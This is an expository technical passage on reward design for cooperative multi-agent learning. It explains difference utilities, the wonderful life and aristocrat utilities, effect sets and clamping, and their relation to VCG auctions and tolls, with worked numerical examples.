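Conventional search methods work on P(G | ε_G, s). Simulated annealing, for example, sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a mediocre one. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari (2003) combined annealing with learning agents to address all three parts at once. In one test, 20 agents each chose a bin for one item, and the goal was to use as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, annealing alone used 6.00 bins on average. Agents with the team reward used 7.84, with or without annealing. Agents with a more learnable factored reward used 3.52, and adding annealing reduced this to 3.32. That last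 improvement is within the error bars, so most of the gain in this test came from making the reward easier to learn.

### What low opacity guarantees

The 2001 paper on payoff functions also links opacity to intelligence with a bound. If E(ε_U | s) is agent i's expected intelligence for U and E(Ω_U | s) the expected opacity of U, then

E(ε_U | s) ≤ 1 − K, where K ≤ E(Ω_U | s).

K is a penalty that keeps expected intelligence below 1, and it can't exceed the expected opacity. If the expected opacity is 0.05, the ceiling on expected intelligence is at least 0.95. A high ceiling is necessary for high intelligence but not sufficient. An agent whose reward depends only on its own move can still do badly, for instance because it has a million moves to choose from or hardly explores.

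Wolpert and Tumer often treat low opacity as a requirement for good learning, and add that the bounds are usually tight in practice. High opacity does force intelligence down if K is close to the expected opacity, but the inequality alone doesn't prove this, because K may be far smaller. K has to be smaller when the opacity is above 1, since intelligence cannot be negative. In the coin example with 100 others, the others' redraws change G by about 4 and a switch by the agent changes it by 1, so the bound doesn't show how badly the agent will do.

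### Giving up some factoredness

Because P(G | s) depends on both conditions, a slightly misaligned reward with much less noise may lead to a higher G. Wolpert and Lawson tested this with 50 agents whose initial moves set off a chain of changes in the system. Each agent's reward was G minus an estimate of what G would have been without its move, but the agents could observe only part of the final state.

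In the factored version, a central source broadcast the full value of G to every agent, and each agent computed the subtracted term from the part of the final state it could observe. The unobserved part therefore remained in the reward as noise. In the other version, both terms used only the observed part. This removed much of the noise but lowered the degree of factoredness to about 90%. When agents could observe 75% of the final state, the less factored version consistently led to a higher G.

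The advantage didn't always hold in a harder task, where G tended to fall in most directions. The less factored reward still did well with 75% of the state visible, but with 25% visible it did worst, below even the team reward. When an agent sees so little of what G depends on, its reward may clearly favor actions that don't improve G.

### How many trials a team needs

Bagnell and Ng (2005) proved in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning* that dilution affects more than simple learning algorithms. They consider tasks in which the world utility is the average of local rewards, one for each agent. One of their theorems covers any algorithm that observes only the average, including a central one that controls every agent and has unlimited computing power.

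The proof uses a task much like the coin example. Each of n agents has two actions, one right and one wrong, and a coin toss decides in advance which is which. The average reward is the fraction of agents that chose correctly, so one trial can produce only n + 1 different results, and m trials at most (n + 1)^m different sequences of results. A deterministic algorithm bases its final answer on this sequence and so has no more than (n + 1)^m possible answers. But there are 2^n ways to assign the right actions, and each answer is nearly correct for only a tiny fraction of them. To come within 0.05 of the best average reward in every such task, the algorithm needs at least

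m ≥ (0.32n + log(1/4)) / log(n + 1)

trials, and the same holds for algorithms that use randomness. Apart from the logarithm, this grows in proportion to the number of agents. Bagnell and Ng give the example of 100,000 traffic lights that might need on the order of 100,000 days of experience. The formula itself guarantees only about 2,800 days, which would still be more than seven years.

If every agent in this task observes its own local reward, it can try each action once and learn which is better in two trials, however large the team is. For more complex tasks, Bagnell and Ng prove that a number of trials proportional to log n suffices if each agent directly influences only a limited number of neighbours and the agents explore well. All agents collect data in the same trials. The logarithm comes from requiring that none of their many estimates be far off.

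In the simple task, these local rewards are factored because no agent's action affects another's reward. In the log n theorem, the algorithm uses the rewards as data to model the whole system, then picks the joint policy with the highest total reward in that model. Factoredness is irrelevant there because no agent tries to raise its own local reward. This method needs fewer trials but can require an enormous amount of computation.

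A third case is Bagnell and Ng's simulation of a computer network arranged in a ring, where a machine is more likely to fail if its neighbour has failed. Here each agent did learn directly from local rewards from its own neighbourhood. The number of trials needed to learn stayed about the same as the network grew to more than 100 machines, while with the global reward it rose roughly in proportion to the number of machines. But they note that local learning is not guaranteed to reach the best result for the team. It probably worked well here because keeping one machine running also protects the machines next to it.

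### Dropping the rewards an agent cannot affect

Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, try to gain the speed of local rewards without losing alignment. Their agents learn by policy gradient, which makes an action more or less likely depending on the rewards that follow it. Some of those rewards would have been the same whatever the agent did. Their effects cancel out on average but add noise to any single trial.

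Le and Ta use a dependence graph to identify the rewards that an agent's action can affect. An arrow runs from agent j to agent i if j's current state or action can affect i's next state. Effects can also travel along several arrows, one per time step. For example, if j can affect i only through k, j's action now may reach i two steps later, so the learning signal for that action leaves out i's rewards from the first two steps and includes all of i's later rewards. If no path leads from j to i, the signal includes none of i's rewards.

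This keeps the agent's reward factored if the graph is correct, because the reward is the total team reward minus terms that the agent's action cannot affect, a form that Theorem 1 allows. Le and Ta prove the corresponding result for learning: the expected policy gradient is exactly that of the team objective. How many samples this saves depends on how closely the agents are linked. According to their bounds, N agents that don't interact need about N times fewer samples than with the standard method, and there is no saving if every agent directly affects every other.

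In practice the graph is usually unknown. Le and Ta estimate it by training one model to predict agent j's action from j's state alone, and another that also uses agent i's state before and after the action. If the extra information noticeably improves the prediction, they draw an arrow from j to i. A missing arrow can remove a reward that the agent affects, so a learned graph no longer guarantees factoredness. Le and Ta prove that the error in the gradient stays small if the graph fits a process close to the real one.

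Learned graphs were tested on level-based foraging, a game in which agents sometimes have to gather food together. The underlying algorithm was either IPPO or MAPPO, two standard policy-gradient methods. Agents learn separately in IPPO and share information during training in MAPPO. The table shows the average score over the middle half of the runs.

| Reward used for learning | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
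| Local rewards only | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Global reward | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Local rewards with a learned graph | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The method brought no improvement on SMAClite, a combat game. Le and Ta point out that their procedure mostly looks for effects of other agents' actions and may miss effects of those agents' states. It also assumes that an agent can tell from its own state which agents can influence it, which fails if, for example, another agent suddenly enters its field of view.

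A simpler version drops only the rewards of agents that the learning agent can never affect. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Syed and Bai, 2025) derives upper and lower bounds on how much this reduces the variance of the gradient. The lower bound increases with the variance of the dropped terms, so the guaranteed reduction is larger while the other agents are still exploring.

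Zhao and Li (2026), in *Aggregate in the Advantage, Not the Ratio*, measured the effect of an agent counting too few or too many of the others' rewards. They placed 20 agents in a ring and made each agent's reward depend on the actions of everyone up to four places away. An agent that counts only its own reward ignores its effect on eight others, which biases the gradient. As it adds more neighbours' rewards, the bias shrinks and the variance grows. The total error was lowest when the agent counted rewards up to about four places away. At exactly four, the sum contains every reward the agent can affect and no others, so counting more adds noise without improving alignment.

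If every agent affects every other agent's reward, no part of the reward can be dropped to reduce noise. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, write the variance of an agent's gradient under a shared reward as approximately σ²_self + (N − 1)σ²_others, so the noise from the other agents grows in proportion to their number. They add a second signal from an engineering model that describes a good state of the system, such as an even load across servers. Each agent learns partly from the shared reward and partly from whether its action moves the system towards that state. The noise in the second signal doesn't grow with the number of agents. In their tests on cloud scheduling and power dispatch, learning converged within 10 episodes on average, even with 1,500 agents.

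Alignment now depends on the engineering model. Yang and Liu prove that the extra signal doesn't create new stopping points for learning, but they assume that moving towards the model's target always improves the team's result. The shared reward could correct a bad target, but its noise still grows with N. To keep the total noise constant, the designer has to give the shared reward less weight as the team grows, so a very large team learns almost entirely from the model.

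## Difference utilities: subtracting the world without the agent

The team reward is noisy because G contains so much that a single agent cannot influence. A designer can subtract some of it without changing what the agent ought to do. A difference utility has the form

g_i(z) = G(z) − f_i(z_-i),

where f_i is any function of the other agents' moves. To see that it is always factored, take two joint moves z and z′ that differ only in what agent i does. The others' moves are the same in both, so f_i is too, and it cancels:

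g_i(z) − g_i(z′) = [G(z) − f_i(z_-i)] − [G(z′) − f_i(z_-i)] = G(z) − G(z′).

The two changes are equal, though factoredness requires only that they have the same sign. If every agent has a difference utility, the collective is an exact potential game with G as its potential.

The choice of f_i therefore affects only learnability, and only through the noise. A difference utility responds to agent i's own move exactly as G does, but its response to the others' moves depends on f_i. Setting f_i to zero gives the team reward. In the coin example, where G is the sum of everyone's picks, subtracting the sum of the others' picks leaves agent i with its own pick and no noise. Adding that sum instead also produces a factored utility, but with twice the noise of G. A good f_i has to follow the others' contribution to G closely.

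### The wonderful life utility

In most tasks G is not a simple sum, and nobody can read off the others' contribution. Wolpert and Tumer get it by computing G a second time with agent i's move replaced by a fixed one, which they call clamping. For the seventh guest at the bar on Tuesday, the calculation has four steps:

1. Write down the actual joint move. Seven agents, including agent i, are at the bar on Tuesday.
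2. Replace agent i's move with "absent" and leave everyone else where they are. Six guests remain.
3. Compute G for both joint moves. Tuesday is worth 2.180 with seven guests and 2.207 with six. The other nights have the same value in both cases.
4. Subtract the second value from the first. The result is −0.027.

This is the wonderful life utility, or WLU. With "absent" as the fixed move, it is the third reward from the bar problem. In general, if k_i is the fixed move that replaces agent i's own, then

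WLU_i(z) = G(z) − G(z_-i, k_i).

This is a difference utility for any choice of k_i, and is therefore factored. The seventh guest received 0.311 for going under equal shares, but under WLU it receives −0.027, exactly the amount by which its visit changes G. The name comes from Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life*, whose hero sees his town as it would have been if he had never lived.

The fixed move doesn't have to be one the agent could make. In the weekly version of the problem, every agent must pick a night, but the fixed move can still be "absent", because the calculation only requires that G be defined for the resulting joint move.

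### Effect sets

In a task that unfolds over time, clamping one move may not be enough. Suppose agent i's choice on Monday changes what a neighbour does on Tuesday. If the designer clamps only Monday's choice, the subtracted term still contains the neighbour's actual Tuesday behaviour, which depends on agent i. That term is then not a function of z_-i alone, so the proof above fails.

The remedy is to clamp everything the agent's move influences. Wolpert and Tumer define agent i's effect set as its current move and every later state, of any agent, that would change if that move changed. The effect-set WLU is G for the actual history minus G for the same history with every state in the effect set clamped to a fixed value.

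The first part of Theorem 2 in the 1999 survey is a version of Theorem 1 for effect sets. A collective is factored if and only if each private utility can be written as a function of G and the states outside the agent's effect set, and this function strictly increases in G. Agent i cannot influence the states outside its effect set, so the past and the other agents' current moves already determine them. A function of those states and G therefore has the form that Theorem 1 allows. The second part, that the effect-set WLU is factored, follows from the first because the overwriting removes everything agent i influences from the subtracted term. The same argument covers any set that contains the effect set.

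To calculate WLU, the designer takes the recorded history, blanks out whatever the agent affected and evaluates G again. The resulting history may be physically impossible. The designer doesn't have to simulate how events would have gone without the agent, whereas the film shows the different lives the townspeople lead because the hero is missing.

Wolpert and Tumer call this independence from the dynamics a crucial strength. The subtraction itself doesn't require knowing the dynamics, but the designer still has to know the effect set, which depends on them because it consists of the states an agent influences. In practice, designers guess which states belong in the set.

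The routing paper gives an example of such a guess. Each agent there decides where one router sends its traffic for one destination. Its choice affects the packets it forwards, the delays of later packets, and eventually what the other routers learn. Wolpert and Tumer ignored the effects that pass through other routers' reactions and learning, but they included all traffic in the same batch with the same destination, even at distant routers that the agent's packets never reached. The private utility compares the total cost of the batch with the cost after erasing all traffic to that destination. They admit that this estimate of the effect set is "clearly rather poor".

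Clamping too many states leaves the utility factored but adds noise, so the agents learn more slowly. If the designer clamps everything, the second term becomes a constant, and the agent is in effect learning from the team reward again. Leaving out a state that matters can make the utility reward the wrong move. Even so, Wolpert and Tumer sometimes omit states on purpose when the agent affects them so weakly that they contribute mostly noise.

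Agents with the same effect set have the same WLU, so they form a small team with a shared reward. In *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer call such groups subworlds and build their design around them. WLU for a subworld clamps all its members at once. It is factored if no subworld influences the later states of another, a condition they call constraint alignment. Grouping two agents on the wrong guess that they affect each other can make the guess correct, because the shared reward makes each agent's learning respond to what the other does, which puts them in each other's effect sets.

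### How much noise the subtraction removes

Theorem 3 compares WLU with G by differential learnability, the version that uses slopes instead of redraws. Write G_CL for the value of G after clamping and ∇ for the gradient with respect to the other agents' moves. Then

(learnability of WLU) / (learnability of G) = ‖∇G‖ / ‖∇G − ∇G_CL‖.

The proof relies on G_CL not depending on agent i. WLU and G therefore have the same slope with respect to agent i, so their signals are equal and cancel in the ratio, leaving only the noise terms.

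The gain is large when the other agents' influence on G hardly depends on what agent i does, because the two gradients are then nearly equal. Wolpert and Tumer give the example of a typical resident of Peoria, Illinois. A stranger in Los Angeles affects the American economy in practically the same way whatever that resident does, so the subtraction removes nearly all of the stranger's influence on the resident's utility.

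Clamping does not always improve learnability. In the earlier two-agent example, G = x·y. Suppose we clamp the first agent's move x to a fixed number k. That agent's WLU is then xy − ky, whose slope in y is x − k, while the slope of G is x. The ratio in Theorem 3 is therefore |x|/|x − k|. If x is 1, clamping to 0.9 makes the utility ten times as learnable as G. Clamping to 0 changes nothing, since the subtracted term is always zero. Clamping to −1 halves the learnability, even though this utility is factored like the other two.

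For the bar problem, Wolpert and Tumer apply the theorem to the week in which 168 agents spread evenly over seven nights, with c = 6. They treat attendance as a continuous quantity, so that each night's value has a slope. With 24 guests the slope is

exp(−4) · (1 − 4) = −0.0549.

If agent i is absent, its own night has 23 guests and a slope of −0.0613, and the other six nights stay as they were. In the gradient of G, each of the 167 other agents contributes seven slopes of −0.0549, one for each night. In the gradient of WLU, six of those seven cancel, and the one for agent i's night shrinks to a difference of 0.0064. The ratio is therefore

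√7 · 0.0549 / 0.0064 ≈ 23.

The survey gives this gain as about 11, but that figure doesn't match its own formula, which for N agents is

√7 · (N − 7c) / [(N − 7c)(1 − e^(1/c)) + 7e^(1/c)].

For N = 168 and c = 6, the size of this expression is 22.9. The two terms in the denominator have opposite signs and partly cancel. If they had the same sign, the result would be 10.7, so a sign error probably explains the 11, and correcting it makes WLU look better.

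The version of learnability with redraws gives a similar figure. In the same week, WLU's learnability is about 0.25, roughly 20 times the team reward's 0.012 and slightly above the equal share's 0.21.

### What to clamp to

In their first papers, Wolpert and Tumer clamped the agent's action to zero, meaning "absent". They noted that the clamping value affects learnability and that a designer should choose it with that in mind. In their 2001 paper on payoff functions, they treated the value as a free parameter and compared three choices, in which the agent is absent, present every night, or "average". An average agent that attends one night a week counts as one seventh of a guest each night.

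The table applies all three to an agent in the even week, again with c = 6 and 168 agents. The gains come from Theorem 3.

| Clamped move | WLU | Learnability relative to G | Attendance figures needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | −0.058 | 23 times | The agent's own night |
| Present every night | 0.312 | 10 times | The six other nights |
| Average | −0.003 | 25 times | All seven nights |

If the agent switches nights, all three values of WLU rise by 0.006, the same as G. The clamps differ in how much noise they leave in the agent's reward. Clamping to "present every night" adds a fictional guest to the six nights the agent didn't attend, so attendance on those nights affects its reward. The average clamp adds only a seventh of a guest to each of those nights, so their attendance affects the reward less.

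By this measure, the average clamp is barely better than "absent", and it requires someone to collect the attendance for the whole week. Wolpert and Tumer prefer the average clamp because it approximates the aristocrat utility, which compares an agent's action with its average action. It also did best overall in their simulations. "Absent" may still be the better choice where communication is difficult.

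### Leaders and followers

To test how badly a wrong effect set can mislead an agent, Wolpert and Tumer changed the bar problem so that some agents lead and others follow. Each leader has two followers, who always attend the night their leader picks, whatever their learning algorithms choose. Each leader contributes R(l, f₁, f₂) to G, where l is the leader's night and f₁ and f₂ are the followers' nights.

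Suppose there are only two nights, 0 and 1, and only two combinations can occur, with R(1,1,1) = 1 and R(0,0,0) = 0. The leader should therefore pick night 1. The designer clamps moves to night 0. If the effect set correctly contains the leader and both followers, clamping turns (1,1,1) into (0,0,0). The leader receives 1 − 0 = 1 for night 1 and 0 − 0 = 0 for night 0, so it learns to pick night 1.

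Now suppose the effect set contains the leader but neither of its followers. When the leader picks night 1, clamping moves only the leader, and the fictional combination is (0,1,1). The leader's reward is

R(1,1,1) − R(0,1,1) = 1 − R(0,1,1).

If R(0,1,1) is 3, the reward is −2, while night 0 still yields 0. The leader therefore learns to pick night 0, which is the worst choice for G. In Wolpert and Tumer's version, the effect set also contains two followers of a different leader, but they don't affect the comparison because they don't react to this leader's pick.

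The value that misleads the leader, R(0,1,1), describes a week that can never happen, because followers always follow their leader. The designer still had to define it because clamping produces combinations without regard to the dynamics. The value is irrelevant if the effect set is correct, but it determines what the leader learns if the effect set is wrong. Even then, the leader would choose correctly if R(0,1,1) were below 1.

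Wolpert and Tumer then tested whether the system could correct its effect sets while running. They again used seven nights, assigned the initial effect sets at random, and chose R so that leaders who ignored their followers would drive G to its minimum. Without correction, world utility started low and fell further, and these systems did barely better than systems in which no leader's effect set contained a follower.

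At week 500, for each agent, a separate procedure used past attendance to find the two other agents whose choices correlated most strongly with that agent's, and put them into its effect set. Wolpert and Tumer call this macrolearning, to distinguish it from the agents' own learning. World utility jumped almost at once and reached the optimum. They repeated the test with randomly generated values of R and made the correction at week 2,000. Performance dipped briefly, then converged to the optimum, while uncorrected systems no longer changed. Each curve is an average over 50 runs.

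The task suited the method unusually well because followers copied their leaders perfectly and the procedure looked for exactly two agents, which was the right number. In other tasks, two agents may behave alike because both react to the same event, and correlation alone doesn't show which one influences the other. The dependence graphs that Le and Ta learn from data serve much the same purpose and carry a similar risk.

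### Charging agents for their side effects

Economists have long studied a similar problem, called externalities. An externality is a cost or benefit to others that a person doesn't take into account when acting. The standard remedy is to make that person pay for the damage, for example through a road toll.

The earlier example of Braess's paradox shows how close this is to WLU. At the equilibrium with the new road, the six drivers' total delay is 552. Without one of the two drivers on the shortcut, the total for the other five would be 399. That driver therefore adds 153 to the total, of which 92 is the driver's own delay and 61 is extra delay for the others. On one of the old routes, the same driver would add only 125, with 93 of personal delay and 32 for the others.

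A driver who counts only personal delay prefers the shortcut by 1. If each route has a toll equal to the delay the driver causes others by taking it, delay plus toll is 153 for the shortcut and 125 for the old route, so the driver prefers the old route by 28. With the clamp set to "absent", the driver's WLU values are these same numbers with the sign reversed, because the designer wants total delay to be low.

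Wolpert and Tumer describe tolls as a special case of their approach in which the designer adds to an agent's goal instead of replacing it. They also report that clamping to the average works much better than clamping to "absent", which they call perhaps the most natural version of "endogenizing externalities".

### Auctions with the same algebra

The Groves mechanism, which Theodore Groves described in 1973, is an even closer relative from mechanism design. *On Learnable Mechanism Design* (Parkes, 2004) sets out the connection. In a Groves mechanism, each agent reports how much it values every possible outcome. The mechanism picks the outcome with the highest total reported value, then pays agent i the total value that the others reported for this outcome, minus any amount h_i that depends only on the others' reports.

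Suppose the others report truthfully. Agent i receives its own value for the outcome plus the payment, and together these come to

G − h_i(reports of the others),

where G is the total value to everyone. This is a difference utility in which the moves are reports. Agent i cannot influence h_i, so it does best by reporting the truth, which leads the mechanism to the outcome with the highest total. Truth is still its best report if the others lie, but its utility then follows their reported values, so it is no longer factored with respect to the true G.

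The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism sets h_i to the highest total value that the others could reach if agent i weren't there. Suppose three bidders value a painting at 10, 7 and 4. With the first bidder present, G is 10. Without that bidder, the painting would go to the second, and G would be 7. The first bidder therefore gains the difference, 3, by getting the painting and paying 7. The other two make no difference to G and receive nothing. This is a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid.

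Parkes concludes that WLU with the clamp at "absent" leads to the same equilibrium outcome as VCG when moves are reports and G is the sum of the agents' own utilities. When a bidder drops out, the remaining bidders get a new allocation, while in the bar the remaining guests stay where they are. This difference arises only because the calculation of G in the auction includes the rule that allocates the painting, so removing a report can change who gets it.

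Tumer and Wolpert nevertheless argue that mechanism design is too narrow for their purposes. The designer must take the agents' preferences as given and often use the same payment rule for everyone. Mechanism design also usually aims for an outcome where nobody can gain without someone else losing, which may not be what the designer wants. For example, an auction can reach such an outcome even when the winner would have paid more, which is a failure if the designer wants revenue.

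Their main objection is that agents given the team reward G may take far too long to get near an equilibrium through learning, and real systems are rarely at one. At equilibrium, G is as good as any other factored utility, so if only equilibrium mattered, a designer free to choose private utilities could trivially solve the problem by giving everyone G. Parkes agrees that the design problem would be trivial by the usual standards of mechanism design, because a collective has no private information to elicit and no incentive problem left to solve. In his view, economists concentrate on incentives and give relatively little attention to computation, while Wolpert and Tumer do the reverse.

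The form was therefore not new. Groves's h_i and the f_i of a difference utility are both arbitrary functions of what the others do, and they leave incentives intact for the same reason. Even the average clamp, with which Wolpert and Tumer outperform the economists' method, fits this form. Wolpert and Tumer did add a new reason for choosing a particular function, which is that it makes the agent's own influence easiest to detect. VCG's choice instead minimizes the mechanism's expected payments to the agents among efficient, truthful mechanisms that people would join voluntarily. They also use effect sets to extend the idea to long histories in which nobody reports anything.

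### Auctions for agents that learn

Parkes applies this new criterion to mechanisms. His hybrid of VCG and WLU sets h_i to the total value that the mechanism would achieve if agent i had reported the average value instead of its own. In an auction for one item, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 0.5. The winner pays the second-highest report or 0.5, whichever is higher. If even the highest report is below 0.5, each loser pays the difference between 0.5 and that report.

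This can cost bidders money. If three bidders value the item at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the winner pays 0.5 for something worth 0.4, and each loser pays 0.1 and gets nothing. All three end up 0.1 worse off than if they had not taken part, which cannot happen to truthful bidders under VCG. Parkes shows that taking part is still worthwhile on average. If the highest report among the others is x, the expected total value with agent i present is (1 + x²)/2, which is never less than x or 0.5. This average is reason enough to join only for a bidder who decides before learning what the item is worth to them.

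In his simulations, each bidder used the Boltzmann rule to learn which of six multiples of its true value to report. Bidders learned to report truthfully faster under both VCG and the hybrid than under the Groves version of the team reward, in which h_i is zero. With five bidders the hybrid was slightly ahead of VCG early on, and with three its lead was clear. The payments under the two rules differ only when the second-highest report is below 0.5. If everyone is truthful, this happens in about 19% of auctions with five bidders and in half of those with three.

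Parkes also tested a bar problem in which players report how much crowding they can tolerate and the mechanism decides who attends. The hybrid did better than VCG with both four and eight players. These groups are much smaller than the collectives Wolpert and Tumer had in mind, and Parkes tuned the learning parameters separately for each payment rule. Still, all three rules give a bidder the same reason to tell the truth, so the differences in learning speed come from what each rule subtracts.

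## Aristocrat utility: comparing an action with the agent's average action

A designer can clamp an agent's move to any fixed value, and the general form G(z) − f_i(z_-i) allows many more subtracted terms than that. All of the resulting utilities are factored, so the designer is free to choose the one that is easiest to learn from. In their 2001 paper on payoff functions, Wolpert and Tumer look for the difference utility with the lowest expected opacity, their measure of noise relative to signal. Under what they call "usually benign approximations", the best term to subtract is the average of G over the agent's own possible moves, with the others' moves held fixed:

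AU_i(z) = G(z) − Σ_a p_i(a) · G(a, z_-i),

where p_i(a) is the probability that agent i makes move a. This is the aristocrat utility, or AU. The name loosely reflects that it measures the difference between an agent's actual action and its average one.

Suppose an agent can choose action A or B. Given what the others are doing, A leads to G = 10 and B to G = 14. If the agent plays A three quarters of the time, the subtracted term is ¾ · 10 + ¼ · 14 = 11. AU is then −1 for A and +3 for B. The two actions differ by 4 in AU, as they do in G.

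In the coin example, an agent that picks 1 with probability p has an AU of z_i − p. This is its own pick minus a constant, so AU removes all the noise.

### Why the average is the best term to subtract

The 2001 paper states this result without a full derivation. Wolpert gave one in 2003, using the later version of learnability, which measures noise as a standard deviation. The proof for difference utilities is as follows.

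1. **The signal is the same for all of them.** The subtracted term cancels when we compare two of the agent's moves, so only the noise is left to minimise.
2. **Write down the noise.** For each move a, take the variance of G(a, z_-i) − f_i(z_-i) as the others' moves vary, then average these variances over the agent's moves with weights p_i(a).
3. **Turn the variance into differences.** A variance is half the average squared difference between two independent draws. So draw two sets of moves for the others, and let Δ(a) be the difference in G between them when agent i plays a. Let δ be the difference in f_i between the same two draws. Their contribution to the noise is ½ Σ_a p_i(a) · [Δ(a) − δ]².
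4. **Choose δ.** The same δ has to serve for every move a. The number with the smallest average squared distance from a set of values is their mean, so the best δ is Σ_a p_i(a) · Δ(a).
5. **Find a function that achieves this.** If f_i(z_-i) = Σ_a p_i(a) · G(a, z_-i), then δ has its best value for every pair of draws at once. Adding a constant to f_i changes nothing.

These steps are exact as long as the others' moves don't depend on agent i's. Opacity is an average of ratios, which is harder to minimise than a variance. In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, Wolpert and Tumer therefore approximate by minimising the expected inverse square of differential learnability instead. This requires further approximations, which they describe as "too long to go through here".

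Concluding that less noise leads to better learning requires assumptions about the learner and the task. Wolpert assumes that replacing G with AU only shifts and stretches the distribution of rewards the agent could receive for each move. The shifts may differ between moves, but the stretching factor and the shapes must be the same for all moves. He expects this assumption to hold roughly when the utility has very many closely spaced values. The designer also has to rescale AU to suit the learning algorithm. Wolpert warns that AU may lead to worse results than the team reward if the assumption fails badly.

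AU is not necessarily the best factored utility either. Theorem 1 also allows nonlinear increasing functions of G, and Wolpert notes that one of these may be more learnable than AU.

### The self-consistency problem

AU depends on how often the agent chooses each action, which changes as the agent learns. The table shows what happens as the agent in the example moves from A to B while the others do not change.

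| Probability of A | Subtracted term | AU for A | AU for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 11 | −1 | +3 |
| 1/4 | 13 | −3 | +1 |
| 0 | 14 | −4 | 0 |

B is always 4 better than A, so an agent that knew both current values would never be misled. But a Q-learner stores its estimates and updates only the one for the action it has just taken. Suppose it has learned −1 for A and +3 for B, then starts playing B three quarters of the time. The estimate for B soon falls towards +1, while the estimate for A, which the agent now plays less often, stays near −1 for longer. The gap between the stored estimates shrinks from 4 to about 2, so under the Boltzmann rule the agent plays A more often than it should.

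With two actions and fixed behaviour by the others, stale entries can narrow the gap but not reverse it, because AU is never positive for the worse action and never negative for the better one. With three actions, the order can change. Suppose a third action C leads to G = 16 and the agent starts out playing A almost all the time. The subtracted term is close to 10, so the agent learns about +4 for B and +6 for C, and switches to C. As it plays C more often, the subtracted term rises towards 16 and the reward for C falls towards 0. The old entry of +4 for B is then higher than the reward for C, although B is still 2 worse, and the agent has to play B again to correct the entry.

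Wolpert and Tumer describe a circularity in computing AU. The designer needs the agent's current move probabilities to compute it, but those probabilities change once the agent starts learning from it. The utility the agent was given is then no longer the AU for its new probabilities.

An agent's average AU is always zero if the subtracted term uses the agent's current probabilities. In the first row of the table, for example, ¾ · (−1) + ¼ · 3 = 0, and the same holds for the other rows. An agent can learn from AU which actions beat its average, but not whether its average has improved. If it chose its probabilities to raise its average AU, and the subtracted term were recomputed each time, it would find every choice equally good, so the subtracted term has to stay fixed while the agent compares its actions.

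### Fixed weights and estimates from past play

Wolpert and Tumer say there are ways around the self-consistency problem, but that using WLU instead is often easier in practice. WLU's clamped action is fixed in advance, so the subtracted term doesn't change when the agent's probabilities of choosing each action change.

Another solution keeps the average but fixes its weights. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* defines AU with an arbitrary distribution f over the agent's moves instead of the agent's current probabilities. With equal weights, the subtracted term in the example is always 12, so AU is −2 for A and +2 for B whatever the agent has been doing. Any f gives a factored utility. WLU is the special case in which f puts all its weight on the clamped move, provided the agent could make that move.

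Fixed weights add noise once the agent's behaviour no longer matches them. Suppose that in the earlier task with G = x·y, the first agent picks x = 1 nine times out of ten and x = 0 otherwise. Its AU is (x − 0.9) · y. Averaged over its own moves, the variance caused by the other agent is 0.09 times the variance of y. With equal weights, the reward is (x − 0.5) · y and the factor is 0.25. With the team reward, the factor is 0.9. Equal weights therefore still remove most of the noise in this example, but they leave nearly three times as much as weights that match the agent's behaviour.

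Wolpert and Tumer used equal weights in their bar simulations. They expected the guess to be more accurate early on than later, when agents have "specialized". Recomputing the average while the system runs would avoid this, but they left it for future work. (Policy-gradient methods later took this route, recomputing the average from the current policy at each update.)

A third option is to estimate the subtracted term from experience. Wolpert gives the example of a tournament in which each player meets one opponent per round and remembers the results. A player can approximate the term by averaging its payoffs from earlier rounds against the same opponent, which weights each move by how often the player made it. This avoids computing what would have happened under a different move, but the same situation has to come up repeatedly and the player has to recognise it. In a bar with 168 agents,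 the exact combination of everyone else's choices will practically never recur.

### The mean-field shortcut

Even with fixed weights, AU can take a lot of computation. The designer has to compute G for every move the agent could have made, while the team reward requires only the G that actually occurred. For an agent choosing among seven nights, this means six extra evaluations of G every week, and an agent with a million moves would need almost a million.

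The shortcut is to average the moves first and evaluate G once:

Σ_a p_i(a) · G(a, z_-i) ≈ G(Σ_a p_i(a) · a, z_-i).

The right-hand side is G with the agent clamped to its average move, so the result is a WLU. Physicists call replacing a fluctuating quantity with its average a mean-field approximation. Tumer and Wolpert give the example of an agent with three possible actions, written as (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If it chooses all three equally often, the designer clamps it to (0.33, 0.33, 0.33).

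The names in the simulation papers can therefore be misleading. Wolpert and colleagues, in their work on search algorithms, use the name AU for a version with equal weights and the mean-field approximation. The same construction appears in the 2001 paper as WLU with the average clamp.

The approximation is exact if the average of G over the agent's moves equals G at the average move. This holds whenever G is linear in the agent's move when the others' moves are fixed, as in G = x·y. The bar's world utility is curved, so the approximation differs slightly from the exact AU. In the even week, with c = 6 and each of the 168 agents equally likely to choose any night, the exact AU is −0.0052, while the average clamp gives −0.0027. Wolpert and Tumer expect good results for any reasonably smooth G.

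Exact equality is more than the designer needs, because a constant error adds no noise. Suppose the 101 agents in the coin example should bring their total to 50, so that

G = −(z_i + S − 50)²,

where S is the sum of the other 100 picks. If agent i picks 0 and 1 equally often, the exact average is −(S − 49.5)² − 0.25, and the average clamp gives −(S − 49.5)². The two always differ by 0.25, so they are equally easy to learn from. The shortcut adds noise only when the size of the error depends on what the others do.

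### When the subtraction removes no noise

Suppose each agent chooses +1 or −1, and G is the product of all the choices. If z_i is agent i's choice and s is the product of the others' choices, then G = z_i · s. If agent i chooses both signs equally often, its average G is ½ · s + ½ · (−s) = 0, whatever s is. AU subtracts this average from G, so here AU equals G.

AU equals the team reward G here. The mean-field shortcut doesn't cause this, because G is linear in z_i and the shortcut is therefore exact. Since AU has the least noise of all difference utilities, no other clamp can improve on G, and some add noise. For example, if the designer clamps the agent to "absent" and multiplies only the others' signs, the reward is (z_i − 1) · s, where s is the product of those signs. This reward is 0 when z_i = +1 and −2s when z_i = −1, so its average variance is twice that of G.

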